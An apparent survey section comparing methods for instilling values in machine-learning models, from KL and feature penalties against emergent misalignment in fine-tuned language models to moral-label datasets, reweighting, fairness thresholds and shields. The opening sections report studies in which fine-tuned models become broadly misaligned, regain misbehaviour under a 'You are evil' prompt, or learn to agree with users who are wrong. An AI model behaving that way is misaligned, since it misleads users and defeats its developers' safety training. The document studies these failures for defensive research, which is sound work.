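### When the penalty stops

Soligo and colleagues (2026), as reported by Kaczér and colleagues, found that the KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that a little further training without it is enough for the misalignment to spread. They attribute this to general misbehaviour being easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. It requires smaller changes to the parameters and is more stable. On this account, the penalty outweighs the tendency towards general misbehaviour while it is applied, but does not remove it.

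Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give this view some support. They tried different training schedules and found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well while keeping the model better aligned elsewhere.

A provider that does all the fine-tuning on its own servers can apply the penalty every time, but it loses that control once someone else has the weights. A penalty that weakens during training raises a similar concern. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty of this kind against subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data.

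The alternatives may be fragile too. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that inoculated models behave well by default, but that a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brings the misbehaviour back, and even a prompt about writing insecure code does so to some degree. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed misalignment after training on insecure code. This seems to favour safe data, but in the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage*, such rapid recovery was largely a result of differences in answer length. After removing those differences, the researchers could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. Kaczér and colleagues did not test whether the protection from interleaved data survives further training.

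None of these comparisons includes early stopping, a simpler method. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training on insecure code and found that misalignment appeared late. By stopping just before it appeared, they kept an average of 93% of the coding behaviour. A KL penalty also limits how much a model learns, so it may help partly for the same reason a shorter run does. Comparing penalised and early-stopped models that had learned the task equally well would show how much the penalty adds.

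### Aiming the penalty at particular values

A developer can make the penalty more selective by changing the text on which it compares the models. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues applied the KL penalty to about 300 separate examples of good behaviour and left the model free to change on the task. When they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, the penalty gave a better trade-off between learning the advice and staying aligned elsewhere than mixing the same kind of examples into the training data.

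This appears to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, who found that safe data worked better than the KL penalty. But they applied the penalty to the harmful examples, where it directly opposed what the model was being trained to do. The two teams also used different thresholds, with Azarbal and colleagues counting an answer as misaligned if it scored below 80 for alignment, and Kaczér and colleagues if it scored below 30. Answers that had become somewhat worse, but not malicious, would therefore count as misaligned only under the threshold of 80.

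The separate examples have to cover the situations that matter. In another experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on problems about greatest common divisors. Some users in the data proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Examples of disagreement prevented this on divisor problems only when the examples were also about divisors.

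Instead of selecting the text, a developer can select the internal changes to penalise. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, do this in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model until it becomes misaligned.
2. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to find the features that changed most.
3. Keep those that cause misalignment when strengthened or weakened in the original model, and reduce it when the change is reversed in the misaligned copy.
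4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a penalty on the chosen features.

Let z_k be the strength of feature k in the new model and z⁰_k its strength in the original. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z_k − z⁰_k)²

If a feature's original strength is 2, a rise to 3 adds a penalty of 1, and a fall to 1 adds none. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the penalty applies to decreases instead. The model can change freely in every other respect.

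Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose 20 features using bad financial advice, then applied the penalty while fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter model on each of six harmful datasets. At one penalty weight, this reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The trade-off was better than that of the KL penalty, persona-vector steering or inoculation prompting, but they did not compare the penalty with interleaved safe data. In a version of the irrelevant-cue control, they penalised randomly chosen features and found no reduction in misalignment, which suggests that the choice of features mattered.

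After several training passes through the data, misalignment returned even at high penalty weights. A new search found other features in the same layer that could produce it, and adding those to the penalty kept misalignment lower. A fixed list of features can therefore become incomplete as training continues.

The method also requires a developer to produce the failure before preventing it, and to define it well enough for a judge to recognise it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used language models as judges, with a written rubric for misalignment. To protect honesty or equal treatment in the same way, a developer would have to write a rubric for that value, whereas a penalty based on a whole reference model does not require the standard to be written out.

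## Labels, edited data and rules as alternatives

Adding enough safe examples to the training data worked better than a KL penalty in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, but Garg and colleagues' penalty on swapped comments worked better than training on those comments. A designer therefore has reason to consider other ways of conveying a preference before choosing a penalty. A bank, for example, could collect people's judgments of cases, edit its records, build a principle into the model, or correct decisions after training.

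### Moral judgements as labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples. Crowd workers wrote most of them, often in pairs that differ slightly, such as a man who holds a lift door for a stranger and one who presses the button to close it. A model has to predict, for instance, which character trait an action shows, whether an excuse for refusing a request is reasonable, which of two experiences is more pleasant, or whether a narrator has done something clearly wrong.

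*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements to give verdicts on everyday situations. Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection as the training data, its verdicts matched the labels people had supplied 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a leading language model of the period. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive, meaning that it predicts what people judge to be right, and acknowledge that its verdicts are sometimes biased or inconsistent.

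The choice of labellers is therefore a moral choice. Hendrycks and colleagues used English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and asked them to rank experiences from the viewpoint of a typical American. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and discarded scenarios on which the labellers disagreed. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples built around the same theories, also excludes cases on which its labellers disagreed. This filtering produces consistent labels, but it leaves out the contested cases, where a designer most needs guidance. Grouping the examples by ethical theory doesn't make the selection neutral either. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, points out that choosing which theory to align a system with is itself a value-laden decision.

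Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS with two other collections into a dataset of 421,662 samples for training language models. The collections use different moral frameworks, so many samples lacked some of the labels. Zeng and Mai trained two classifiers to fill them in. One classifies whether a scenario is acceptable under a given ethical theory. Its F1 score was 0.91 overall but only 0.79 for commonsense morality. The other rates from 0 to 4 how a scenario stands on a moral foundation such as care or loyalty. It gave the exact rating 54% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time.

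The 96% is less impressive than it looks. Zeng and Mai list weights based on how common each rating is. If these weights are inversely proportional to frequency, about 90% of the training ratings are 2, 3 or 4, so a classifier that always answered 3 would be within one point about 90% of the time. So many labels in the merged dataset are a model's rough guesses about human judgement, and a model trained on them will learn their errors too.

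Zeng and Mai then fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on mixtures of moral and general data. They tested whether the values it endorsed matched the actions it chose. F1 was 0.849 with no moral data, 0.852 when moral data made up 10% of the mixture, and 0.838 at 70%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gain at 10% may be noise. The test also measures only whether values and actions agree, so a model that rejected honesty and chose dishonest actions would score well.

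Even with careful labelling, an individual decision can depend on a few labels. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) looked for small changes to the labels that would reverse a network's prediction for one person. They ranked the training labels by their estimated influence on that prediction, flipped the most influential ones, retrained the network and checked whether the prediction had changed. On four larger datasets, flipping at most 0.1% of the labels reversed the prediction for 9% to 22% of the people tested, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% when labels were flipped at random. The decisive labels differed from person to person, so the same few errors would not change a fifth of all decisions. Still, a refused applicant could reasonably ask whether a few past judgments in the training data determined her result.

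### Moral structure from pretraining

A language model already has some information about morality when developers give it moral labels. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral concepts inside seven base models, trained only to predict text, and the seven versions further trained to follow instructions.

In one study, researchers computed a direction in a model's internal representation for each of five moral foundations. They averaged the model's activations on scenarios about the foundation and subtracted the average on contrasting scenarios. They then measured how far the activations for Reddit posts, which people had labelled by foundation, pointed in that direction. Posts about a foundation scored higher than other posts in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation.

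The separation was sometimes slight. Yu and colleagues report that every AUC exceeded 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, but they used the layer with the clearest separation for each combination, which favours a positive result. Stronger evidence comes from adding the directions to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted steadily, as expected, as the researchers added more of the direction.

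Further training changed this structure but did not create it. It sharpened the representation of care in one Llama model and weakened the representations of all five foundations in one Qwen model. Labels may therefore mostly adjust concepts that a language model already has, which would explain why a modest number of labels can have a large effect. But a model can represent a concept without acting on it. For example, it may distinguish posts about care from posts about loyalty and still give callous advice.

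Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2020 that once models learned more ethics in pretraining, their representations might provide a regulariser, or training penalty, for selecting good actions over bad ones. Jiang and colleagues mention later work that used Delphi as a "value prior" for agents trained by reinforcement learning in text-based stories. Such a system uses labels to train one model to judge actions, then uses that model's judgments to help train another.

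### When a penalty is the same as relabelling

For some penalties, a designer can get exactly the same model by editing the labels. In the earlier example with two equal-sized groups, 60% of Group A's labels and 40% of Group B's are positive, and the model gives each group a single score. With a squared-gap penalty at λ = 0.25, training produces scores of 0.55 for Group A and 0.45 for Group B.

Now suppose the bank drops the penalty and edits the labels until 55% are positive in Group A and 45% in Group B. With 1,000 people in each group, this means turning 50 of Group A's approvals into refusals and 50 of Group B's refusals into approvals. Training then minimises

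½(a − 0.55)² + ½(b − 0.45)²

which is lowest at the same two scores. Rearranging the earlier condition for Group A's penalised score shows why:

a = 0.6 − 2λ(a − b)

The right-hand side acts as an edited label rate, so the penalty in effect relabels the data, and training determines the size of the edit. At λ = 0.25, the fitted gap is 0.10, so the edited rate is 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55.

This holds for any penalty that depends only on the model's outputs for the labelled cases. A designer could record the penalised model's outputs and use them as probabilistic labels. With squared error or log loss, those outputs are then the best possible fit, so training without a penalty would reproduce them. Relabelling saves no work, though, because the designer would have to solve the penalised problem first to find the labels.

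Editing labels and adding a penalty are no longer interchangeable once the penalty also applies to unlabelled inputs. Suppose the bank has 10,000 undecided applications from a region where it has never lent, and it penalises the approval gap there. Two models can agree on every past application and still have very different gaps in the new region, and editing the old labels won't necessarily favour either model. The bank could label the new applications, but it would then have to decide every case, whereas the penalty only requires a view on the gap.

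They also differ when a feature that the penalty concerns never varies independently in the labelled data. In the earlier example where repayment record and postcode always agreed, the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, whereas the slope penalty also determines how that sum is divided. If the bank edited the labels so that 70% of applicants with two good features repaid instead of 80%, and made the matching edit for those with two bad features, the best sum would fall from 1.39 to 0.85, but the labels still wouldn't determine how to divide it. To learn the division from data, the bank would need labelled applicants with good records and bad postcodes.

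### Reweighting and added examples

Reweighting changes how much each training case counts without changing its label. In the two-group example, the bank can count each positive label in Group A 0.81 times as much as a negative one, which lowers the weighted share of positives from 60% to 55%. In Group B, it can count each positive label 1.23 times as much, which raises the share from 40% to 45%. Training on the weighted cases again gives scores of 0.55 for Group A and 0.45 for Group B.

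Reweighting the training cases cannot add a kind of case that the data lack, such as the applicant with a good record and a bad postcode. It also has little effect on a network large enough to fit every label, because the loss on each case is then close to zero whatever its weight.

Added examples can fill such gaps if someone knows the correct labels. In *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, Asai and Hajishirzi (2020) used logic to generate new questions and their answers in two ways, then added them to the training data. If the sun looks larger from Mercury than from Earth, the answer to "Which planet would the sun appear smaller from?" must be Earth. If a tsunami makes wood wetter, and wetter wood weathers more, a tsunami leads to more weathering.

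They also tried a penalty based on the same rules. For a question q with correct answer a, and a reversed question q′ with correct answer a′, the penalty is

λ | log p(a | q) − log p(a′ | q′) |

If the model gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty is 0.41λ. If it gives both a probability of 0.05, the penalty is zero, so a model can avoid the penalty by being equally wrong on both answers. Asai and Hajishirzi add the penalty only after some ordinary training, since early predictions may be too inaccurate for it to help.

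The table shows the percentage of correct answers (F1 for HotpotQA) and the percentage of examples that broke the rules, on three sets of questions.

| Training | WIQA: correct | Broke rules | QuaRel: correct | Broke rules | HotpotQA: F1 | Broke rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 74.9 | 12.0 | 81.1 | 19.2 | 75.5 | 65.2 |
| Paraphrases added | 75.2 | 12.3 | 83.3 | 14.5 | – | – |
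| Penalty only | 75.8 | 11.4 | – | – | – | – |
| Logical examples added | 76.3 | 6.0 | 84.5 | 13.5 | 78.0 | 6.3 |
| Logical examples and penalty | 77.0 | 5.8 | 85.1 | 10.3 | 76.9 | 7.2 |

On WIQA, the added examples halved the violations, while the penalty alone barely reduced them. But the comparison favours the added examples, because the penalty applies only to questions that have a counterpart. On its own, it could use only the 7,525 suitable examples already in the data, whereas augmentation created another 24,715. Combining the two methods gave the best results on WIQA and QuaRel, but on HotpotQA the penalty made both figures slightly worse.

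The paraphrases are a useful control because they add data without adding logic. On QuaRel, they achieved most of the reduction in violations that the logical examples did. Asai and Hajishirzi's conclusion that this kind of augmentation brings no notable improvement is true of WIQA but not of QuaRel.

Augmentation worked much better here than in Garg and colleagues' experiment, possibly because of the labels. Reversing a question usually reverses its answer, so a model that ignores the changed word gets one of the two questions wrong. A comment keeps its label when its identity words are swapped. The answer to a reversed question also follows logically from the original answer, while a designer who swaps identity words has to check for asymmetric pairs, where the swap should change the label.

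### Principles built into the model

Designers can use rules at several points. Rossini and colleagues used rules to generate training targets, so the rules were another source of labels. A designer can also build a rule into the form of the model, as in monotone networks.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, compared models of this kind with a free neural network. Their data came from the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare. They used about 12.5 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their structured models give each side of the road a value

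v = Σ uᵢ lᵢ + Σ c_m f_m

where lᵢ shows whether a character of type i is present, uᵢ is that character's weight, f_m shows whether principle m applies, and c_m is the principle's importance. The predicted share of people who save the left side is exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right)). If one side's value is higher by 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will save it.

| Model | What it assumes | Accuracy |
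|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | Every character counts the same, animals included | 57.1% |
| Animals and people | All humans count the same, and so do all animals | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | Each type of character has its own weight | 73.2% |
| Expanded | Swerving and crossing illegally also matter | 76.3% |
| Expanded, with six comparisons | The type of dilemma also matters | 77.1% |
| Neural network | No moral structure | 77.4% |

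With as much data as a large laboratory study provides, the structured models did very well. The network overtook them only above about 100,000 decisions, so built-in principles can partly replace data. The structured models fail when principles conflict in a way the designer did not foresee. The expanded model predicted that 41% of people would save a pregnant woman crossing illegally rather than a cat crossing legally, but 78% did, and the network predicted 80%. Agrawal and colleagues found such errors by looking for dilemmas where the network did much better, then added the missing principles by hand.

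Their aim was to explain what people choose, and a designer with a normative aim would read the table differently. The model that counts all humans equally is ten points less accurate than the utilitarian model, but this is a fault only if the players were right to value some people more than others. The six comparisons that nearly closed the gap include men against women, fit people against fat people, and high status against low status. A designer who thinks these should not decide who lives would leave them out and accept the lower score. The model's structure would then guarantee that they don't affect its choice in any possible dilemma, which labels cannot do.

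### Thresholds set after training

Another rule gives each group its own approval threshold without changing the trained model. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared this with methods that act before or during training, using equalised odds as the fairness condition. They argue that previous comparisons put thresholds at a disadvantage, because researchers compared models with different underlying accuracy and required thresholds to meet the fairness condition exactly while letting other methods meet it approximately.

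Their remedy, unprocessing, removes a fairness method's effect on the decisions. They keep a model's scores and choose the group thresholds that give the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. For each of five datasets from a US census survey, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them, and pick the single most accurate.
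3. Adjust that model's group thresholds to meet each level of tolerance.
4. Compare the results with the original 1,000 models on new data.

In every case, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of unfairness, within the margin of error. Further tests, which brought the total to 11,000 models on six datasets, gave the same result. A 2016 theorem gave reason to expect this, because it shows that adjusting a model's thresholds is close to the best way to equalise error rates if the model's scores are close to the best possible in squared error.

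This is the strongest evidence against training for fairness, but all the data was tabular, and none of the tested methods was a smooth penalty such as HSIC or the prejudice remover. A fairness method also produced the most accurate underlying model on three of the five census tasks, so such methods can still improve the scores to which a bank applies its thresholds. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may partly explain the higher accuracy, since one method took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

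They left out the COMPAS and German credit datasets because both have serious flaws. The coding of the German data makes it impossible to recover an applicant's sex accurately. This flaw also weakens Rossini and colleagues' results, which depend on a rule that rates women and men differently.

Thresholds can also equalise groups by making decisions less accurate for one of them. Suppose a bank can approve 80% of creditworthy applicants in Group A while approving only 10% of those who would default, but in Group B it must approve 20% of defaulters to reach the same 80%. To equalise the error rates at 80% and 20%, the bank must make extra bad loans in Group A, partly by deciding some cases at random. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing error rates to differ by up to five percentage points removed the need for random decisions. Legal limits on using group membership also apply to thresholds,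 and equalised odds still relies on correct labels.

### Shields that watch the running total

A shield monitors a classifier's decisions as it makes them and overrides some to keep results for different groups within a limit. *Fairness Shields* (2024) presents four types. One covers a fixed number of decisions and keeps every run of that length within the limit. The other three cover repeated periods, and their guarantee depends on how often members of each group appear. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes the method as minimising the cost of interventions while strictly enforcing the fairness condition.

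This is a stronger guarantee than a training constraint can provide, since a model can meet a limit in training and still exceed it on new applicants. In the experiments of *Fairness Shields*, overriding decisions usually reduced accuracy only slightly. The loss was larger when the limit was tighter and smaller when the classifier had already learned to be fair, so a shield and a penalty can work together.

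The drawback is that an applicant's result may depend on who applied before her. Suppose the two groups' approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points over 100 applications, 50 from each group. After 99 applications, the bank has approved 25 of 50 people in Group A and 22 of 49 in Group B. Refusing the last applicant would leave Group B at 44% and the gap at six points, so the shield must approve her however poor her record is. The same application might have failed a day earlier. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) tries to avoid abrupt interventions like this by overriding decisions with a probability that rises as the running total becomes more unfair. Its short-term guarantee then holds only with high probability, and each decision depends more on chance.

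### The routes compared

| Route | What people supply | Where it acts | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Verdicts on individual cases | Training data | Nothing beyond fit to the verdicts | The model learns the labellers' errors, and the labels may not cover new cases or separate linked features |
| Reweighting | Target rates, or a theory of how the labels went wrong | Weight of each training case | Target rates on the training data, if the model can fit them | Weights cannot supply missing kinds of case and barely affect a network that fits every label |
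| Added examples | A way to alter cases, and the right label for each result | Training data | Nothing, though the model sees the cases that matter | Some altered cases deserve a different label, and equal labels do not ensure equal scores |
| Built-in structure | The form of the principle and the inputs it covers | Design of the model | The principle holds for every input | The designer overlooks a conflict or a relevant input |
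| Group thresholds | Each applicant's group, reliable labels and a tolerance | Decisions, after training | Error rates within the tolerance on the data used to set them | The law may forbid them, and equality may require worse decisions for one group |
| Shields | Each applicant's group, a limit and a cost for each override | Sequence of live decisions | Fixed-length shields keep every run within the limit | An applicant's result can depend on who came before |
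| Penalties | A measure that a program can compute, and a weight | Training objective | Nothing, since a better fit to the labels can outweigh the penalty | The model satisfies the measure without serving the value behind it |
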